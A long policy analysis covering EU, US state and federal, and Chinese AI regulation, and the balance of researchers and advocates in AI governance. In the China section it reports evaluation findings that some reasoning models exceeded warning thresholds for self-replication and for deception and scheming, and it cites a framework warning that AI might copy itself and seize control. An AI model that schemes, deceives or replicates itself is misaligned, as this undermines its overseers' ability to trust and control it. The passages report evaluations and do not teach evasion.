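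That is mainly a problem of proportionality, because a procedure that is reasonable for Google may be excessive for a company whose model is far behind the best. EU law doesn't allow burdens that are out of proportion to their purpose, so the Code lets small companies comply in simpler ways. Its chairs assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. To keep the number that low, they asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or give developers a quick way to contest the label.

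RCG had asked for an AI Office with its own legal personality, independent of the Commission, but the EU put the office inside the Commission. The chairs thought its staff were skilled but far too few, and wanted 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also reported that, because of urgent deadlines, nobody at the office was assigned to study where AI was heading, and they recommended creating a technical foresight unit to do it.

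## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Washington

Most of America's leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have their headquarters in California. The state's legislature passed a bill to regulate them in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He asked a group of researchers for advice, and a year later he signed a milder bill that other states and members of Congress have since copied.

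### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the first bill, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to switch such a model off.

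The economic case for liability is that a catastrophe would harm the public far more than the company responsible, so without liability companies will probably spend too little on prevention. Supporters also thought SB 1047 required little of companies. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that most of the bill's safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it to the state and following it. Sixteen companies had promised something similar in Seoul that May.

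OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Critics worried most about open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't foresee everything that others will do with its model, so the threat of a lawsuit might stop it from releasing the model openly. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this would hurt universities and small companies, which depend on open models. Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but this addressed only part of the objection.

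In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models. Michigan Public (2024) quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and reports his concern that strict rules would burden Californian companies in a global race. These objections conflict, because the danger from small models would justify a wider law and the burden on companies a lighter one.

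In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action noted that 32 of the top 50 AI companies on a Forbes list were based in California. They meant this as a reason for the state to act, but it also shows how much the state could lose if companies left.

### The governor's expert report

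Newsom asked three academics for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks (Governor of California, 2025). They were Li, of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published that June. Bommasani later helped to found STABL. Three of the people who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter also contributed to the report, Reuel as a member of the writing group and Bengio and Anderljung as reviewers of a draft.

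The report takes no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues faced an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international report that Bengio led. If governments act early, their measures may be useless, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late. Bommasani and colleagues reply that prediction and history also count as evidence. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

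They draw mainly on the history of three industries:

- **Tobacco.** Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the companies' own studies confirmed it. In public the companies emphasised doubt, and they lobbied successfully to keep the first federal warning, in 1966, to a single line. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states.
- **Energy.** A 1968 report for the American oil industry's trade association thought that carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise by 25% by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company called such projections speculative.
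- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread to 5–10% of all connected computers within a day. Security stayed weak, and by one estimate consumers now lose the equivalent of 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year.

From these cases, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require disclosure early, have outsiders check what companies disclose, and expect early design choices to last. The cases are good evidence that companies sometimes hide what they know about their products, but weaker evidence about AI, because two of the industries are notorious for deception and the researchers caution that AI companies may have different motives. The report adds short examples of rules that worked, such as seat-belt laws, but no case in which early rules held back a useful technology, for which an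 opponent of regulation might have cited nuclear power.

The evidence about AI companies is more direct. In an index of 14 major developers, the average score was 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing how they address them, and 15% for disclosing how people use their models. The report therefore focuses on getting information from companies. Its eight principles do not include liability for catastrophes or an off switch.

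### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 1047 | Expert report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write, publish and follow one | Disclose safety, security and testing practices | Large developers publish and follow one |
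| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Independent assessment, with legal protection for researchers | No audits and no protection for outside researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers serious dangers that break no law, but only for staff who work on safety risks |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Developers must report, and users may | Developers report within 15 days, and the public may report |
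| Threshold | Training compute and cost | Fit it to the law's purpose and update it | Training compute and revenue, with a yearly review |
| Liability for catastrophes | Yes | Not among the principles | No, but fines of up to $1 million for breaking the rules |
| Off switch | Yes | Not among the principles | No |

SB 53 adopts the report's advice on incident reporting almost completely but weakens its advice on whistleblowers and disclosure. The whistleblower protections cover few employees, and the disclosure rules leave out how people use the models, the area where companies had scored worst. SB 53 drops the advice on outside checks. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement before the final vote. SB 53 also lacks a legal safe harbour for outside researchers, which Longpre and colleagues had proposed and the report had endorsed.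 The EU's Code had adopted a narrow form of this safe harbour two months earlier.

Without outside checks, a company can comply while revealing very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose published framework describes its precautions only briefly and generally. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that California has any realistic way to demand more.

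Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which does not cover small, specialised models either and whose revenue threshold concentrates the heaviest duties on even fewer companies. But SB 53 is less of a burden, because publishing a document that most of these companies already had costs much less than facing a lawsuit over a disaster. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

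The expert report probably helped by showing which parts of SB 1047 a sceptical governor could accept. Wiener added the disclosure rules to SB 53 a few weeks after the report was published. But safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection were already in SB 1047, so the report supplied reasons and political cover more than new ideas.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53. The amendments removed the ban, replaced a threshold based on training costs with one based on revenue, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

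Parts of the New York law are still stricter than California's. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write some further rules. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois has since passed a similar law that includes an audit requirement, which California had dropped. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed but that the state lacks the capacity to run them. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome, and Illinois can't write detailed rules to prevent this.

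### The AI Action Plan and state laws

At the federal level, President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated regulation mainly as an obstacle, but it included several measures that researchers had promoted. These were government tests of frontier models for national security risks, research on how to interpret and control AI, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and ways to verify where advanced chips are, among others. They help the government understand AI or keep it from adversaries, and none limits what an American company may build. More than 10,000 people and organisations had sent comments, so it is hard to say whose advice officials followed.

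At the launch, Trump called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". Lawyers call it pre-emption when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* quotes the speech approvingly. Thierer gave this statement to Congress as an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Senator Ted Cruz wanted to use the 2025 budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting a federal standard. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recounts how Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year compromise, then turned against it because it might let technology companies exploit children. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation from the bill.

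In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state laws without waiting for Congress. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, reports that only the Justice Department met its deadline, by setting up a task force to sue states. The department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in April 2026, and a court blocked the law within days. But a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and in March the White House had asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens".

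### The federal bills of 2026

By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Blackburn's draft would override any state law that conflicts with it. A bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent role in developing voluntary practices.

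The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft in June. Trahan wrote that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities announced in April, had persuaded her to support it. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency rules repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The draft goes further than SB 53 in that it would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license independent auditors and write rules about their conflicts of interest. It would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks.

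Even so, the draft has gaps. It doesn't make clear what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. It also protects employees only if they report a violation of federal law, so someone who reports a legal but dangerous practice could lose their job.

In return for these rules, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models specifically, for three years. Bullock thinks this could block more state laws than it seems to, because courts would judge a law by its effect rather than its wording. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law stops states from doing. A state rule about chatbots and children might be struck down for the same reason if companies could comply only by training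 their models differently. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far, but worse than nothing unless Congress narrows the limit on state power.

Others rejected the draft outright. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats' AI commission refused to use it as a basis for talks. Anthropic argued that any pre-emption should be read narrowly, with unclear cases decided in favour of the states, according to WLF.

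In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would set uniform national standards, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

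### Advice to the new Congress

None of these bills passed before the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump can still veto what they pass. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

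Democrats also haven't settled who will write the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their powers. States may act sooner, since Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won full control of six more states.

Researchers and advocates gave different advice after the elections. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Just Security) that Congress, not the states, must act decisively because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto is useful because Trump would reject a strict law, which gives Congress a reason to write a light one that deals with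 the main concerns.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) warns against an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI down. It prefers that moderates in both parties work together to spread the technology. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, sees the industry's money and access as the main danger. Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, wants public oversight, public science and protections for people. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver rules.

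### Where the same evidence leads to opposite advice

The people in this debate mostly agree about what current models can do, and none of them seems to deny that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, but they drew different conclusions from it. Bullock concluded that the federal government must build up expert staff now, because it can't do so in the middle of a crisis. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a related model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock saw this as further proof that officials needed a proper legal process.

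Londono argued the opposite in the Washington Examiner. More powerful models will always bring additional risks, according to Londono, so a government that tightens its rules after each advance will keep tightening them and may stifle the technology before anyone understands its benefits.

Bullock and Londono both expect more capable and riskier models, but Bullock worries more about a disaster that the government isn't ready for, and Londono about benefits that never arrive. They disagree largely about values, particularly about who should bear the burden of proof, so test results can't settle the question. In June 2026 the Cato Institute (2026) published a restatement of four light-touch principles from 2023. Their author still believed in them after three years of rapid progress in AI, which suggests that the advice never depended much on what the models could do.

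Both sides can also cite history. Thierer credits America's lead in digital technology to Congress's decision in the 1990s to leave the internet largely unregulated. Bommasani and colleagues use the internet to show how neglecting security early can do lasting damage. Both may well be right, since the internet grew quickly and is still insecure. The choice between them depends on how much insecurity the growth was worth and whether an AI failure would be as survivable as a computer virus.

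Other disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate. One is how much state laws differ, since supporters of pre-emption object to a patchwork of 50 different laws. Frontier safety laws differ little so far, because the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical and a company can write one framework for all three. Laws on chatbots and automated decisions differ more, and an estimate of what companies spend on compliance would show how much this matters. Illinois will also provide some evidence on whether auditors are useful when companies pay them.

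Who should make the rules is partly a separate question from what the rules should require. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress has overridden state laws on new technologies, it has usually done so to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the others, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. These reasons all apply to the development of frontier models, where the case for federal rules is strongest, but they apply much less to how a local school or employer uses AI.

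Congress has also tended to override less state law than the White House now wants. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 1978 law deregulating airlines stopped states from controlling fares, routes and services, but left their rules on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences in place. Aviation was well understood by then, so Congress could tell which state laws would be affected, whereas nobody can yet list the state laws that the Great American AI Act would cancel.

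Some Democrats, such as Representative Valerie Foushee, oppose overriding state AI laws in any form. Many others' positions depend on what they would get in return. Bullock expects that most AI safety advocates would support or at least tolerate a federal law that replaced only the three state safety laws with something stronger. The Trump administration wants a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. If the new Congress wrote a strict one, some of those who now object to differing state laws might prefer to keep them.

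## How research reaches AI policy in China

China has no national AI law either, but its ministries have issued binding rules on particular uses of AI since 2021. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, worked backwards from the text of these rules to find out where each provision came from. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

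1. Something changes in the world, such as a new kind of app, and creates a problem.
2. Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology determine how officials see the problem and which solutions they will consider.
3. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies debate what to do.
4. Party and government bodies, which compete with one another, write the rule.

Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi directed the AI rules, though foreigners tend to assume that he makes every important decision, as he did with the "zero Covid" lockdowns. Sheehan could often trace the rules' provisions to think tanks or academics.

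### From a news app to a rule on algorithms

The first of these rules covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the rule back to Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a magazine that the app didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't teach its users values. This alarmed the party, which had always been able to hold a person responsible for the stories a news outlet featured. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published a rebuttal that month and three attacks on recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In April 2018 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), made app stores remove Toutiao for three weeks.

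The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) knew how to control content but had little technical expertise, so in early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms. A state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, led the work. It held workshops with academics and companies, and drafted technical requirements and a voluntary pledge. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms as a subject for legislation. The CAC published a draft rule in August 2021 and the final version that December. The rule requires platforms to adjust their lists of hot topics by hand to suit the party's line, and to let users turn recommendations off.

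The rule also protects workers when an algorithm sets their schedules and pay. This protection began with applied research. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their surveys in a long article about riders who ran red lights to meet algorithmic deadlines. The article caused a public outcry, and advisers who helped draft the rule told Sheehan that this was why it protects workers. Meituan, one of the two main delivery companies, later said that its software makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Anecdotes suggest that the job is still gruelling.

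So applied research reached a draft rule within a year of the article, without help from macro-strategy. But the advocacy was unlike anything on Moës and Jeanmaire's map. Journalists could publicise the riders' conditions, but police often detained riders who led strikes over those conditions.

Companies influence the rules too. In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed replacing the word "deepfakes" with the more neutral "deep synthesis", and the CAC used the new term in its next rule. Tencent had used the term for AI-generated media in general, and the CAC did the same, although officials had been worried mainly about face-swapping. Tencent may therefore have helped bring about a broader rule than it wanted. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI that would have required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could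 guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft intensely, and the final version was much less strict.

### Advice that outsiders can't see

The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule and ask some of them to write parts of it. This can give Chinese scholars a more direct role in drafting rules than most of their American counterparts have. But the CAC doesn't always name its advisers, and those who speak publicly about their role may not have had the most influence.

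The rule on recommendation algorithms also created a registry, in which companies must describe any algorithm that could sway public opinion. Sheehan found several possible origins for the registry. A Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through a search advertisement. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Chinese ministries had also long kept registries of many kinds, including one for blockchains that the CAC set up in 2019. The algorithm registry has since become much more important, because officials began to withhold registration from chatbots until satisfied that they were safe.

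Advice to the top leaders is even harder to trace, because scholars and state think tanks send it in internal reports that the public never sees. In October 2018 the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI, and Xi said at the same meeting that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Official accounts included Xi's remarks but not what Gao said, so outsiders can't tell whether the lecture influenced Xi.

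Influence is harder to trace in China than in Brussels, where campaigners could count the Commission's meetings with lobbyists. In China, the best evidence is usually distinctive wording that appears first in research and then in a rule, or an account from someone who took part. The protection for delivery riders is unusual in being supported by a participant's account. A lack of such evidence doesn't show that researchers had no influence.

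### Scholars' drafts of an AI law

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would start preparing an AI law for the legislature. Scholars soon published their own versions. A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law that August. The second version, from April 2024, would require a licence for AI activities on a government "negative list" and only registration for everything else. According to *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the aim was to avoid overburdening the industry.

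Another group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft AI law in March 2024. It would put heavier duties on "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size or use. This category resembles the EU's category of models with systemic risk, but the draft leaves the exact levels to be set later.

China has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The State Council planned to submit its draft in 2024, according to Akin Gump. In March 2026 the head of the legislature promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Two months later the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation. Zhang's *South China Morning Post* article *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law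 mean* described this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up such a law, although the State Council had announced one three years earlier.

On 3 November 2026 an official at the state planning agency again promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to the Caixin news report *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Scholars at Zhejiang University had published another draft law a few weeks earlier.

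The delay may be deliberate. Chinese regulators tend to issue a narrow rule quickly and replace it when it proves inadequate, which makes a single law less urgent. Cities and provinces are also passing their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine 瞭望, presents these laws as trials for later safety regulation. In Washington, by contrast, differences between state laws are one of the main arguments for overriding them.

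The scholars' drafts may still influence the eventual law, since ministries consult some of the people who wrote them. But the government hasn't published a draft of its own for outsiders to compare with theirs.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The CAC's early rules were mainly about content, but Chinese researchers also work on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a risk management framework for developers. It defines "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards and control access if their model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or release if it reaches a red line.

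The framework draws on foreign work. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had introduced the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which also influenced the EU's Code. One biological red line is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The tests recommended for this red line include two American benchmarks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

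Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 Chinese, American and European models and found that none crossed a red line. Some of the testing used free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
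| Self-replication | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Deception and scheming | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most may be above the yellow line |

The last result is uncertain for much the same reason as the virology scores. The researchers tested models' knowledge and their ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and said they would need detailed threat modelling to conclude more. All these models are now old, and newer ones had tended to score worse on safety in several areas.

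Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which is a problem for a framework that tells them to control access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts the framework for such models. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't see who uses them, stop users from removing the safeguards or take the model back. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers need a larger margin of safety and should act on lower levels of dangerous ability before release. They add that the largest models are expensive to run and modify, so well-resourced attackers can misuse them most easily. The cost would offer some protection against the lone attackers in Righetti's model, at least until somebody sells cheap access to a modified version.

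Tse and colleagues don't examine how open release affects the risk of losing control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that it increases this risk. That is debatable, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to behave dangerously, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

Concordia produced the paper with the developer Z.AI, which had promised in Seoul to produce a safety framework but apparently still had none in 2025. Z.AI's involvement is therefore progress, but the paper offers guidance to developers in general, which is weaker than a promise by Z.AI to hold back a particular model.

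Official guidance covers some of the same risks. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, followed by a second version a year later. The first version already mentioned that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and that it might copy itself and try to seize control from people. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September 2026. A security minister may mean quite different risks from Concordia's, such as foreign espionage or unrest.

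### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster on international AI cooperation than on its own AI law. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to set it up in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026.

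The state news agency describes the organisation's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its description doesn't mention inspections or sanctions, so the organisation looks weaker than most of the four agencies that Dafoe imagined in 2018. The organisation fits China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, which, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, favours broad multilateral arrangements and helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities. A treaty to limit superintelligence would need US participation and a way to check compliance, and this organisation seems designed for other purposes.

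### Foreign research on China and the idea of a race

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which many Americans took as the start of a race. Jeffrey Ding examined the plan in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in March 2018, a few months before Dafoe's agenda. As a study of one country's policy, it can be read as applied research, but it also served as macro-strategy for readers in Oxford and Washington, who needed to know whether a race was under way and who was ahead.

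Ding found that China's leaders were serious about AI, which supported the idea of a race. But he also found that companies and local governments pursued their own interests under the plan, and that Chinese researchers and companies were discussing AI ethics and safety. On his index of countries' potential in AI, based on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, China scored 17 and the US 33. China led only in access to data, and American export controls later exploited its weakness in hardware. The scores depended on rough indicators and are long out of date, but they were evidence against the belief that China was about to overtake the US.

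In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries got ahead in past industrial revolutions more by spreading new technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies over decades than by inventing them first. If AI is similar, a lead of a few months would bring little advantage, and the payoff for winning in a race model would be much smaller. People who expect AI to automate its own development can reply that a short lead might then grow too fast for rivals to catch up, so history would be a poor guide.

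Sheehan concludes that China's main goals in regulating AI were to control information, deal with AI's effects on society, and build a strong AI industry, and that global leadership in regulation was a bonus. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, described a race to set the rules, warning that the US couldn't let its rival "write the rules of the road" for AI. But China started with recommendation algorithms, an unlikely choice for a government trying to set the world's rules, since few people abroad were discussing them. Chinese policy analysts had even hoped that the EU would finish its AI Act first, so that they could learn from it.

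Better knowledge of China hasn't necessarily made American policy less competitive. In 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that people were overestimating China's abilities in AI. Five years later the commission's first recommendation to Congress was a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China did.

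## Researchers, advocates and funders

Some people in the field think governments too often ignore research like Ding's because the field employs too many researchers and too few people who press officials to act on the findings.

### How many people do this work

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimates that about 500 people in 49 organisations worked full-time on "non-technical" AI safety in 2025, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. The accompanying table lists only 45 organisations and 489 people. Of those 489, 79 work at organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy groups, and another 85 work at the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

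McAleese searched for organisations online, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff work on AI safety. The count lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. The count also omits people who study these risks at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups. It includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, RAND or the Institute for Law & AI. Most economists who study AI and jobs wouldn't qualify either, though they do applied research.

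McAleese estimated only 100 people for 2022. The field has grown quickly, but probably not fivefold in three years. At McAleese's growth rate of about 30% a year, it would have slightly more than doubled, so the rest of the increase in the estimates presumably comes from more thorough counting.

### Researchers and advocates in the US

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, made a separate count in 2025. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers working on AI governance in the US and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

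Working from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical researchers, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who wants to leave AI entirely to companies.

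Green-Lowe didn't publish his list, because some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest in catastrophic risks. He offered to show it privately to people with specific doubts, but outsiders can't easily check how he classified anyone.

Green-Lowe also excluded 22 people at Epoch AI and ten at his own organisation. Counting Epoch's staff as researchers would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates to 4.0, and counting his own staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1. A bigger problem is that many researchers also brief officials. He calculated that if they spend a tenth of their time on this and are half as effective at it as professionals, the ratio is still almost three to one.

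He had an interest in the result, because his organisation was running out of money and he used the figures to urge funders to move money from research to advocacy. Researchers probably do outnumber advocates, since McAleese's much rougher figures also suggest this, but this doesn't show that the balance is wrong.

### Surveyors and carpenters

Green-Lowe thinks the balance between research and advocacy is wrong because advocacy is the field's central job. AI companies have strong reasons to release products too early, and he thinks only new rules will change that. Research mostly helps the people who ask for those rules.

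He compares the field to a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but five surveyors and one carpenter will produce hardly any houses. The value of supporting work depends on how many people it supports, so supporting workers should rarely outnumber central ones.

With 56 advocates, hiring another researcher is better than hiring another advocate only if the researcher makes those advocates at least 1.8% more effective on average. One excellent study might do that, but it is hard to believe that each of 200 researchers does.

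Green-Lowe also ranks work by how many steps it is from changing companies' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, advocacy is one, and drafting a law is two. Commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general theory, which would include most macro-strategy research, is four. A theoretical paper has to influence critics, then drafters, then advocates, then legislators, and it achieves nothing if any of them ignores it.

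This argument assumes that research only makes advocates better at what they already do. But research can also change what they should ask for, so a study showing that a popular rule would backfire is valuable even if there are few advocates. Researchers can also sometimes reach decision-makers without advocates. Companies and governments ask GovAI for advice directly, and the European Commission put researchers in charge of drafting its Code of Practice.

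### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe's best evidence is a list of eleven "orphaned" policies. Researchers have proposed all of them, but as far as he knew, nobody had worked out the details and taken them to decision-makers. These are some of them:

| Policy | What he thought was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Wording for a company's charter, and someone to ask companies to adopt it |
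| Permission for AI companies to discuss safety standards without breaking antitrust law | A draft letter for the Justice Department to sign |
| Compulsory insurance for AI developers | The minimum cover, and which harms it includes |
| A crisis hotline between governments | Who answers it, and what they may decide |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | The cost of the necessary chip features, and how long they would take to build |
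| Limits on autonomous weapons | The text of a treaty |

Green-Lowe acknowledged that he might have overlooked some work, and at least one idea on his list already had a sponsor. The Chip Security Act would address part of the monitoring problem.

Most of the missing work on the list is policy recommendation, which is itself a kind of research. An advocate can't ask a senator to make insurance compulsory, for example, until somebody has decided how much coverage companies should buy. So the field may need different researchers as much as it needs fewer of them, which is a slightly different conclusion from Green-Lowe's. He partly agrees, and advises researchers who don't want to become advocates to draft laws, or at least to write papers specific enough for someone else to turn into laws.

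His own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, learned from doing this. When it drafted a bill to create an AI safety office, people kept asking which government department would run it. NIST might have been its first thought, but NIST doesn't regulate, and NIST staff said they didn't want to start. The Center probably wouldn't have learned this from a review of the academic literature.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

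The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and in three cases a congressional office had accepted its changes to a draft bill. Its main proposal was a licensing system for the most advanced AI models.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had supported the organisation, but most of the large AI safety funders had turned it down. Former staff think that funders set too high a standard for advocacy, but they also blame the organisation, which hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early on. Its closure is therefore only weak evidence that funders are biased against advocacy, since they may have doubted this particular group.

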